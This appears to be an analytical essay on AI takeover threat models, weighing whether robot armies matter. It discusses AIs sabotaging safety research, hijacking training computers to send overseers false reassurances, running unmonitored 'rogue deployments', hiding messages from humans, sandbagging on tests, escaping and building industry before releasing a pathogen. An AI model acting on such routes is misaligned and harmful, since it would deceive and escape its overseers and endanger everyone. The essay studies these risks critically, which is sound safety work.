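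In the path to takeover that Greenblatt considers most likely, AIs sabotage safety research, let people believe that all has gone well, and do useful work while humans hand more and more over to them. He considers a robot coup less likely. By the time the AIs need to act openly, they run the armies and almost everything else. Automated armies still make the final step of takeover easier, but they are one of many things that people have handed over. This fits an estimate that robot armies raise the risk moderately.

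### The off-switch

Greenblatt thinks that a reliable off-switch would be awkward to build because it must resist tampering by AIs that may be very clever and versatile, while still letting people trigger it remotely. Engineers often protect a device by sealing it and cutting its outside connections, but a remote switch has to be able to receive a signal. Anything that blocks the signal, such as a metal cover over the antenna or a few metres of earth above a tunnel, will stop the switch from working.

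Engineers could instead build robots that stop unless they receive a fresh signal every hour. Covering the antenna would then disable a robot rather than free it. But an enemy who jammed the signal could disable the entire army, and few generals would accept that risk in wartime. A week-long interval would make jamming less of a threat but give rebellious robots up to a week to act. The AIs might also forge the signal if they could steal the codes.

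In its advice on autonomous weapons, Forethought recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch controlled by humans, so that stopping a robot does not depend on its neural network having learned to obey. This would help if the network ignored an order to stop, but much less if AIs also designed, built and repaired the robots, because they could alter the switch. Human inspectors could look for such changes, but they would need to understand the design without relying on the AIs that produced it.

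The switch also has to work on nearly every robot. If it stopped 95 per cent of an army of 100,000, 5,000 armed robots would still be active, and the attempt to turn them off would have alerted them. That might be tolerable if human troops could deal with 5,000 robots. A country that had disbanded most of its human troops would need the off-switch most, but would also be least able to rely on it alone.

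### Shulman's disobeyed order

Shulman describes a quieter scenario, in which someone gives an order to a largely automated military and the order "is not obeyed". Humans can do nothing about it, because the forces that might have compelled obedience are the ones disobeying.

In the Patel interview, Shulman places the decisive failure much earlier, in computer security. Developers supervise an AI using computers, which run the software that adjusts it after human feedback and any tools for examining its internal workings. An AI that took over those computers could send its supervisors false reassurances while it did as it liked. Humans, believing they had made their AIs safe, would then build robots, factories and weapons. Shulman expects automated industry to grow extremely fast, so the robot army might be only months old when it stopped obeying.

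When Patel asked whether people would really give one AI access to all the robots, Shulman replied that in his scenario the AIs have designed the robots' software to be vulnerable from the bottom up. Patel compared this to the case of Ken Thompson, who helped develop the Unix operating system and explained, on receiving the Turing Award, how he could plant a secret login for himself in Unix machines. If one programmer could hide a secret login from expert colleagues, many AIs working together might hide one from inspectors who understood the software less well.

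This account explains how several safeguards could fail together. If AIs had corrupted the tests, the reports and the off-switch, passing one check would be no evidence that the others worked. But it also makes the army less central to the danger, because people have already lost control of their AIs by the time the order goes out. Shulman adds that AIs could use an automated industrial base in much the same way even if no government had built a formal military. On his account, keeping human soldiers would deny the AIs a ready-made army but would not fix the earlier security failure.

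Even a victorious army might struggle to keep control. Patel raised the Taliban and the Vietcong, who outlasted the United States with far older weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from easily suppressing local resistance. An AI might ignore such limits, and he thinks it would be overwhelmingly good at surveillance, because it could analyze what the cameras and microphones in billions of existing smartphones picked up. This answer seems too quick, because the phones and networks would have to keep working in a country where a large part of the population had reason to smash them. Robots would have to guard them, repair them or hunt down everyone who stopped carrying a phone.

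### What human coups show

Forethought describes four ways people might use military AI to seize power. The machines might openly obey a single leader, they might secretly obey someone outside the chain of command, or a hacker might take control of them. Plotters might also use advanced AI to secretly build their own force. The first three routes require a state that has already automated some of its forces.

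A takeover would not require the state to have automated all its military forces. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could prevent other forces from intervening. A government might therefore keep most of its human soldiers and still be vulnerable.

Much of this applies when the plotter is an AI. Hacking works the same way whoever does it, and a misaligned AI in a military system resembles an AI with a secret loyalty, except that it is loyal to no human. The AI might even have the easier task, because misalignment could arise in training without anybody intending it. A human plotter has to build the loyalty in, which would currently take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought mentions demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. These show that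 such behaviour is possible, but researchers trained it in deliberately, so they are weaker evidence that it would arise by accident.

Human conspirators also have to recruit other humans, any of whom might betray them. Greenblatt thinks AIs could run vast conspiracies more easily because they would not depend on untrustworthy recruits. The AIs might also be more meticulous and much better at computer security.

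A few battalions can be enough for a human coup, but this is less likely to hold for an AI. In a human coup, the rest of the army may stay in its barracks because officers expect to keep their posts under the new ruler, do not want to fire on fellow soldiers, or think the matter is already decided. Only the third reason would help an AI that openly declared itself in charge. Other units would have strong reasons to fight it and little reluctance to shoot at machines. Human plotters also take over a country where civil servants keep working and farmers keep selling food, which an AI could not count on. It would probably need a much larger share of the armed forces than a general would, or some way to keep the rest from moving.

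An AI could avoid part of this difficulty by letting a human lead the coup. Forethought considers plotters who have failed to align their AI without realising it. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. Other units would see an ordinary coup led by a human, and might stay out of it for the usual reasons. But the AI would need to find a human who wanted to seize power and could get into a position to do it, so precautions against human coups would also protect against the AI.

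### From targeting software to an army

Current military AI is far less capable than the forces in these stories. Targeting software may pick out a vehicle in a satellite image, but people still arm and refuel the aircraft that attacks it. Misaligned targeting software could cause a terrible strike on the wrong target, but it could not hold an airfield against people who came to switch it off. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* likewise plays down the idea that the American military is building a self-aware superintelligence, and attributes the risk to the speed and scale at which people come to rely on machine advice.

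Many of these systems also do only one job each and do not work together. A program that steers a drone cannot plan a coup or enlist the program another company built to sort radar signals. An army of separate, narrow systems would lack the common purpose that a body of troops can have.

One reply is that a capable AI outside the weapons could do the planning and hack many narrow systems at once, disabling some and using the others. Forethought notes that today's militaries are already vulnerable to cyberattacks, and it expects future weapons to share more weaknesses. If AIs from a single project designed most of these weapons in a hurry, they might reuse much of the same software, so that a few flaws would expose most of the weapons. Buying from several companies would not necessarily help, because three seemingly independent drone manufacturers might all use the same AI model to write their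 control software.

This reply makes the argument more plausible but weakens its conclusion. An AI that has to break into hundreds of well-defended systems needs to be extremely good at hacking, and might then have other ways of gaining power. Automation most reduces the capability an AI needs to take over when the misaligned AI already runs the machines, and least when the machines are simple, come from unrelated sources and stay off shared networks. Two militaries with the same number of robots could therefore pose very different risks.

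The other reply is that the present gap may not last. If Shulman is right about the pace of automated industry, a country could go quickly from targeting software to a robot army, and it would be rash to wait until the robots exist before thinking about how to control them. But his prediction depends on AI first transforming manufacturing, and anyone who doubts that this will happen quickly can reasonably expect more warning.

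### Rival armies

Greenblatt's story has two robot armies built to fight each other. If only the American AIs rebelled, China would still have its own forces and good reason to fear what had happened in the United States. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a LessWrong post about human disempowerment, argues that a takeover cannot reach its final step if other AIs would stop it, or if humans keep control of the dangerous equipment. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that it would be difficult to synchronise takeovers of different countries because each might need a different method. An AI might secretly advise the ruler in North Korea, for example, but work through an elected puppet in the United States. While one AI was taking over the first country, other AIs could take over the rest.

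Shulman answers by assuming that AIs have subverted all the AI systems in the world, so the rival army is on the same side. This is easier to believe if most countries buy their AI from the same few developers, but national policy may discourage this. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping calling for "complete self-reliance" and mastery of all core AI technologies, and systems developed separately are less likely to contain the same hidden flaw. Both countries' systems could still be misaligned independently if their training methods had similar faults, but the two armies might then have conflicting goals.

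AIs with different goals could still cooperate against humans if both expected to gain. Shulman thinks they would have little trouble communicating. Encrypted messages are hard to stop, and AIs could hide information in web pages, scientific papers or the internal networks where they work, using references that only an AI would understand. Trusting each other would be harder, because an AI that proposed a joint coup would give the other AI something valuable to report to its own government. The commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* mentions, with some scorn, the theory that AIs could bargain by revealing their source code, which humans cannot do. Even if AIs could reveal their code, it is hard to predict what a neural network will do from its code without good methods for interpreting it. Humans could use the same methods to inspect their own AIs.

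Shulman accepts that AI factions that failed to agree could end up in mutually destructive conflicts, but he doubts that the threat of destruction would deter an AI as much as it deters a government. Developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems during training, which may favour AIs that place little value on any single copy. An AI might accept a devastating war if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial civilisation. Shulman calls rebuilding in this way a very extreme technological demand, and an AI that could not do it would have much the same reason as a human government to fear a rival's missiles.

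An AI could also try to keep its victory secret. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure*, the AI rules through human puppets because nobody would welcome an AI takeover in any country. Foreign governments would see the usual president or general giving the usual speeches and would have no reason to attack. A sudden robot coup could hardly stay hidden, because robots would be fighting in the capital and cyberattacks would be spreading through the country. An AI that feared foreign intervention might therefore do better not to use its robots for a coup, and instead to work through the officials who believed they commanded them.

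## The argument that military automation hardly matters

Some writers argue that military automation is a minor detail because an AI that could defeat every government on Earth could presumably also get weapons. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that militarisation bears on points that are "mostly not in doubt". He thinks the real dispute is whether humans can detect failures and correct them in time. Thane Ruthenis considered drone armies negligible because a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build its own. FeepingCreature, a pseudonymous commenter, pointed out that civilian robots can also use guns.

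These remarks rest on different assumptions. Ruthenis has a very able AI in mind. FeepingCreature's point needs plenty of capable robots but not a brilliant AI, since a country that banned military robots and had ten million household ones would still have ten million machines with hands. Wentworth's remark is about where people actually disagree, and he has a point, because few people who accept the idea of a hostile superintelligence go on to ask where it would find rifles. Together the remarks suggest this argument:

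1. An AI that could win with an automated army could get the weapons it needs without one.

2. Keeping armies out of its hands would therefore barely reduce its chance of taking over.

3. The outcome depends on whether humans notice that the AI is misaligned and correct it in time.

4. Military automation has little effect on whether they do.

Wentworth's emphasis on correcting problems in time fits a fear that Adler attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think we may get only one attempt to align a superintelligence. When a test pilot crashes, engineers can study the failure and build a better plane, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave no engineers to do the same.

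The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Militaries may keep their failures secret, as Khursheed and Turner warn, which makes detection harder. Correction can also require force. Normally an engineer can shut a model down, but if the AI's human allies are guarding the building, the government has to send police or troops, and these might be the robots that disobey in Shulman's scenario. Wentworth could reply that by then the government has left correction too late. That is plausible if the AI is a superintelligence, but the troops might still succeed against a weaker one.

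Ruthenis's point depends on how quickly and secretly an AI could build its drones. Suppose it needs 100,000 drones, and each week there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody discovers the project. At 1,000 drones a week, the work takes 100 weeks, and the AI has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of finishing undiscovered. At 20,000 a week, the work takes five weeks and the chance is about 90 per cent. The chance would also be about 90 per cent at the slower rate if the AI hid the project well enough to cut the weekly risk to 0.1 per cent. An AI that already ran an army would not have to wait for drones to be built, but this would be a large advantage only if it could neither build quickly nor hide well.

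### Whether military research brings general AI closer

People who think military automation hardly matters sometimes add that military research does not push AI towards general intelligence. Software that guides a missile does one job, and improving it teaches engineers little about building systems that can plan, write programs and do science. So someone who worries mainly about how soon dangerous general AI will arrive could reasonably ignore missile guidance.

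This claim about research concerns when a dangerous AI will exist. It is easily confused with the claim that a capable AI could get weapons anyway, which concerns what the AI could do once it exists. Either claim could be true without the other. If no military laboratory ever contributed an idea to general AI, but a civilian company built one and an army put it in charge of its drones, the claim about research would be correct, but military automation would still have given the AI weapons.

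Militaries now use general-purpose models, including Claude at the Pentagon, but this does not refute the claim about research, because companies build such models largely for civilian customers. Patel writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that AI systems are currently getting smarter through training on specific economically valuable tasks, such as coding. Military contracts would speed up this progress only if they brought money, data or political support that the companies would otherwise lack. Governments could supply plenty of all three if they came to think general AI would decide wars, and Shulman's argument about distrust between countries gives them a reason to think so.

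The claim is less reassuring than it used to be. It appealed partly because narrow military software could not plan a takeover, however badly it was built. But a general model that drafts plans for a headquarters is the same kind of system that people worry about in civilian life. When the civilian version gets better at planning or deception, the military version probably will too, even if armies contribute nothing to progress in general AI.

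### Weapons that nobody has invented yet

The case for dismissing military automation is strongest when the AI can invent its own weapons. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers". According to the summary in Cold Takes, such an AI could develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but powerful enough to overcome human militaries. Greenblatt's example is nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules.

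Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that he thinks very superhuman AIs could develop weapons even if people forbade it. By that stage, AIs would be writing so much of an AI company's software, so quickly, that they could run what he calls a "rogue deployment", using the company's computers without anyone monitoring them. They could use a large share of its compute to design weapons, copy themselves to outside computers, and direct laboratory experiments through people who did not know what the experiments were for. This might not look odd, because a company that wanted its AIs to cure cancer could already have technicians following instructions they didn't understand.

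If this worked, it would make little difference whether the defending army consisted of robots or humans, because the new weapons would defeat both. But nobody knows whether such weapons are possible, or how many experiments an AI would need to develop them. An AI that can do a year's thinking in an hour still has to wait for a chemical reaction to finish or a cell culture to grow. Greenblatt himself says he is unsure about the physical bottlenecks of takeover.

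Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how it would do so. Their 2025 book tells a detailed story of human extinction, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes their caveats that the story is only an example and that nobody can know for sure how events would go. They often draw analogies with chess, where a beginner playing a strong program can predict that he will lose but not which moves will beat him. On this view, demanding to know exactly how a superintelligence would get its weapons is like a beginner expecting to win because he cannot see how he would lose.

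*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the book, suggests that an AI might have many ways to affect the physical world. With internet access, it could do anything a remote worker or hacker can do. It could get people to help, sometimes just by asking, or take over robots, though it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. But being able to act in the physical world does not guarantee victory there. Crime bosses have run their businesses from prison, as the supplement points out, but the state still kept them there.

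Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* considers chess a poor model for large social systems, which it suggests are probably too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever. It doubts that a superintelligence could perfectly predict battles or steer voters to the result it wanted. This seems right about perfect prediction, but an AI would not need it. A general who predicts battles somewhat better than the enemy can win a war, provided he has an army.

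A chess game also begins with equal forces. A decent club player should beat a program that starts with only a king and one pawn against a full set of pieces. With a smaller handicap, such as a missing knight, a strong program would still beat most people. Skill can make up for missing pieces up to a point, and a better player can overcome a larger handicap. An AI that starts without armed forces is at a handicap against states that have them, but the chess analogy does not show how large it is.

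### Losing the information first

In a longer scenario from LessWrong, the AI uses force only after humans have lost track of what is happening. An AI company takes advice on research and strategy from an AI system that it doesn't understand. The advice is so good that the company keeps the system secret to protect its lead. The system breaks into rival companies and installs copies of itself in their best models, or strikes a deal with the models already there. It then encourages a company to build helpful robots, which prove very profitable. The AI may also start a war to speed up their adoption. Within a few years, the United States, China and Russia all depend on robots in their economies and armed forces, and the information on officials' screens is false.

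The false screens have a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while showing the technicians normal readings. Once the AI has deceived everyone in this way, it hardly matters whether it uses military drones, a virus or a war between humans. In the scenario, automating the economy is harder than killing people, because the AI needs machines that will keep working when the people are gone.

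This story illustrates a view close to Wentworth's. The armed forces are automated by the end, but humans lose when they can no longer detect what the AI is doing. Generals with human troops would see the same false information on their screens.

Human troops do have one advantage here, because they can see for themselves. If a port has burned down while headquarters believes it is operating normally, infantry stationed there will notice and can send someone to say so. Robot sentries would report through the computers that the AI had corrupted. Military automation would therefore remove a source of information independent of those computers, and could help the AI keep people deceived.

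The precedent, Stuxnet, also fooled only the staff of one plant for a limited time, and security researchers publicly identified it in 2010. Deceiving several rival governments about their whole economies for years would be far harder. The scenario addresses this difficulty by starting with an AI that is already superhuman. Its author also compares the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated the Aztecs by ordinary attacks and sieges. The comparison shows that a few large advantages can be enough to win without anything like magic. But those advantages included steel and gunpowder, so the Spanish are a poor example of people who won without superior arms.

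### Hundreds of millions of AIs without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. He imagines an AI that can do anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and whose main advantage is its many copies. If he is right, the argument for dismissing military automation might apply to AIs well short of superintelligence.

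Karnofsky gets this number by comparing how much computing power it takes to train an AI and to run it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The estimate is rough, but even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be about 30 million of them. The copies could also earn money to rent or buy more hardware, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly raise their number to billions.

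He imagines an equally large population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. They could earn money, recruit allies and do research on weapons, and it would be foolish to ignore them just because they could not fight physically. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. Civil wars have warning signs too, and people still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together.

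The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that humans could reach the AIs' servers on Earth but not the other planet. Karnofsky recognises that humans might attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. A human ally could be its legal owner. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and pretend to work for the company. Neither method requires force as long as the AIs' control stays secret.

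Force matters again when somebody discovers the AIs' headquarters. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might by then have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, or that the AIs could make a deal with a government for protection. He thinks it could be "pretty straightforward" for them to defend some territory if they were already operating large numbers of drones and other military equipment. Defeating the rest of humanity would then take overwhelming military equipment, extremely powerful weapons, or the ability to disable or control most of the equipment other people had. Military automation would give the AIs some of that equipment and might make the rest easier to disable.

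Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if humans ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available hardware. A single AI could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some allies and start earning money to rent more computers. To outsiders, it might look like a group of people renting servers to trade shares. He thinks this world could be even more dangerous in many ways, because the AI would have little competition for server space.

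This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that keeping AI out of the armed forces would be enough, but it does not show that doing so would achieve nothing. The AI in this example begins with no drones, so it has to grow very large before anyone looks closely at its trading business. If the authorities find it early, they can send forces it does not control. An AI that already ran part of an army could survive being discovered earlier, so it would have less need to hide well.

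### How far intelligence yields power

Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the extent to which cognitive labour, or thinking, helps with takeover is "a big source of disagreement". Forecasting takeover requires estimating how fast AI will improve, how much useful thinking the improvement will provide, and how far that thinking will go towards gaining power, and an error in any of these estimates affects the forecast. For example, Greenblatt is unsure whether any AI could quickly persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, though he thinks takeover would be much easier if it could.

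Patel thinks that many people conflate intelligence with power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide variety of domains, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is more like skill with abstract ideas, the people with the most of it do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Donald Trump's power comes from the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

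A commenter replied that, among humans, these talents belong to different people. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a president may not know what physics could do for him. An AI might have both talents, along with thousands of copies working towards the same goals. This is a fair objection to Patel's examples, because they involve humans, who cannot copy themselves. But even a gifted politician has to win office to gain authority, and people might be reluctant to elect or obey an AI.

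Patel's view casts doubt on many stories of AI takeover, but it also undermines the argument that military automation hardly matters. That argument assumes that a clever enough AI could gain the same power without an army. If cleverness does not readily produce authority, an AI that is given authority gains something it could not easily have got for itself. A military post gives its holder such authority, because subordinates obey whoever holds it. An AI that commands a brigade of robots but is no cleverer than an average colonel might have more power than a far cleverer AI that only answers questions in a laboratory.

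Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are more sceptical still. They reject the idea of superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is narrow, since an AI could win every debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests.

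If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, control of an army matters a great deal. Armed forces that answer to humans are one of the external limits on AI, and automating them would mean choosing to remove that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably worry less than this suggests, because they think it is not particularly hard to control AI systems without aligning them, and because they expect institutions to change slowly. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology. Armies may also adopt new technology faster than air traffic control does, since an army that is losing a war has a reason to use equipment it would otherwise have tested for years.

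Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting an extraordinary claim with a series of thought experiments rather than evidence. The same criticism applies to anyone who dismisses military automation on the grounds that a superintelligence would win without an army. That argument requires confidence about what a superintelligence could do, and nobody has ever observed one.

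### How long AI stays near human level

According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. An army would make the most difference before superhuman AI exists.

Greenblatt's remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest why. He thinks that when AIs can first automate an entire AI company, the immediate chance of a takeover is probably not very high, "because what are they going to do?", but that it rises as they become more capable. He thinks humans might keep control of misaligned AIs at around human level, and perhaps somewhat above it, but is pretty sceptical that they could control AIs far beyond it. A robot army would give AIs near human level one way to take over, but more capable AIs would have other ways.

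How much military automation matters in practice depends on how long AI stays near human level. If it passes through that stage in six months, few countries will have time to automate their forces, and those who dismiss the subject will be largely right. If it takes ten years, countries could build large robot armies while AIs still need them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues about robots in general that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for them to take over.

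People can partly choose how long this period lasts. Greenblatt would like developers to pause at around the level where AI can automate an AI company, to give them time to study the systems and get useful work out of them. A pause would also prolong the period in which an army could determine whether a takeover succeeds. If a government agreed to a pause and spent it building robot divisions run by the existing models, it would lose some of the safety it had gained.

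A misaligned AI near human level might behave well until it or its successors were strong enough to win without an army. Keeping weapons from it would then only postpone the takeover. But people could use the delay to find and correct the misalignment, and on Wentworth's own account, whether they do so decides the outcome.

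## Biological weapons: destruction, threat and control

People who think an AI could take over without an army usually have an engineered pandemic in mind. A pathogen could kill more people than any army could, and soldiers would be vulnerable too. It is harder to see how a pathogen would give an AI lasting power, since the AI would still need another way to run power stations and occupy cities.

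### A weapon that depends on knowledge

The AI that Shulman described to Patel starts with control of its servers but hardly any physical equipment. Shulman compares two ways of speeding up AI research: better software, which improves every chip a company already owns, and better chip designs, which help only after someone manufactures the new chips. For the same reason, an AI that wanted hard power early would prefer methods that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as hacking and biological weapons. Shulman calls biological weapons the weapon of mass destruction least dependent on large amounts of physical equipment. Nuclear weapons require uranium mines, centrifuges, and missiles or aircraft to deliver them, whereas an infectious disease spreads from person to person.

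The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme employed about 50,000 people but, according to Shulman, did not develop very much with the technology of the day. He thinks modern biotechnology is far more potent and that AI will make it more so. But if a superpower got disappointing results from a programme that large, something other than a shortage of workers was holding it back. An AI might supply missing knowledge, but its intelligence would help less if the obstacle was the slow, unreliable work of getting living things to behave as intended.

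*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security News Wire, October 2026) reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen. The available evidence is about AI helping people with such work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the Internet alone and 77 to use the Internet plus the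 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five who had only the Internet (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance could easily account for the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, respectively. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

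They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated from it that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, the language models would have made success less likely. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tenfold improvement for beginners using mid-2025 models, but its results are too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Participants with language models got further through the intermediate steps, which suggests some of them might have finished given more time.

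The result surprised people who knew the field. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were for a 27 per cent success rate with language models and 12 per cent without. These high expectations had some basis. A researcher on the trial recalls in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

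Part of the explanation is that good laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models also often gave plausible but wrong answers. An analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, likewise found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

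Models have improved a good deal since the summer of 2025, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why beginners are a poor guide to an AI acting for itself

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much a model helps a novice, who has to think of the right question and notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on biology problems done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the Internet. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one virology test, according to the Hindustan Times article, leading experts scored 22 per cent, novices with models 28 per cent, and the latest models by themselves 55 to 61 per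 cent. In such cases the human reduces the model's performance, which would not happen to an AI acting for itself.

An AI would still need somebody to do the physical work. A sensible AI would use trained technicians or laboratory robots rather than undergraduates, and a trial with beginners is very weak evidence of how well that would go. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real plot. The participants had a stocked laboratory, and nobody was trying to catch them. They were also copying something known, while an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would probably need something new. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the danger from an AI acting for itself.

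Tests with experts are more relevant, because an AI might well work through experts. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Teams that included specialists used the model to write reports. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, a slightly older model. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

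Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi agrees, but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Both complaints seem fair. A threshold gives little warning if the developer sets it after seeing the results.

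These tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A misaligned model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly on the biology tasks. These reports give no sign that Mythos 5.2 did so, but a low score is less reassuring when the model might be misaligned.

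The same applies to safeguards. Anthropic blocks most biology research requests in Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the model, and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted one. This hinders malicious customers, but it would do little to stop an AI that had copied itself to outside computers or was using its developer's own machines unmonitored. Controls on physical supplies might work better, because even an escaped AI would have to obtain materials. Homeland Security News Wire lists a report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which would apply whether the buyer was working for a terrorist or an AI.

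### Killing most people

The most extreme thing an AI could do with such a weapon is try to kill everyone. RAND examined this possibility in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, and left aside whether it would try.

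The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk than nuclear weapons. They thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected. But even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

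The analysis relied on what is already known about each threat, so its conclusion is only as reliable as its guesses about what a future AI could do. It also considered human extinction, which is more than takeover requires, because an AI does not have to kill the last few thousand people if they can no longer threaten it.

The threat from survivors would depend heavily on how lethal the disease was. If it killed 99.99 per cent of Americans, about 34,000 would be left, scattered across a continent and busy finding food. They might never learn where the AI's servers were. If it killed 90 per cent, 34 million would be left. If troops died at the same rate as everyone else, the survivors would include about 130,000 of the 1.3 million on active duty, enough to destroy some data centres.

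Soldiers might also be more likely than average to survive a pandemic. A submarine crew can spend months at sea without meeting anybody, and a remote base can close its gates. So the people most likely to escape one include some with very powerful weapons, and they would not need to defeat the AI in battle if they could cut off its electricity.

The electricity supply might fail without people to maintain it. According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers expect that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that released a pathogen today would kill most of its opponents but also the engineers who keep its servers running, so it would cause a catastrophe without gaining power.

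### Greenblatt's version: industry first

The version of the story that Ryan Greenblatt described to 80,000 Hours avoids this problem by changing the order of events. An AI escapes from its developer, perhaps staying in contact with a copy still inside. It then builds an independent industrial base, meaning enough robots, or humans under its control, to keep power, chips and repairs going without the rest of humanity. It releases biological weapons only after that, killing almost everyone. Greenblatt thinks this is technically feasible, and that AIs no smarter than humans could in principle do it if they were fast and extremely well coordinated.

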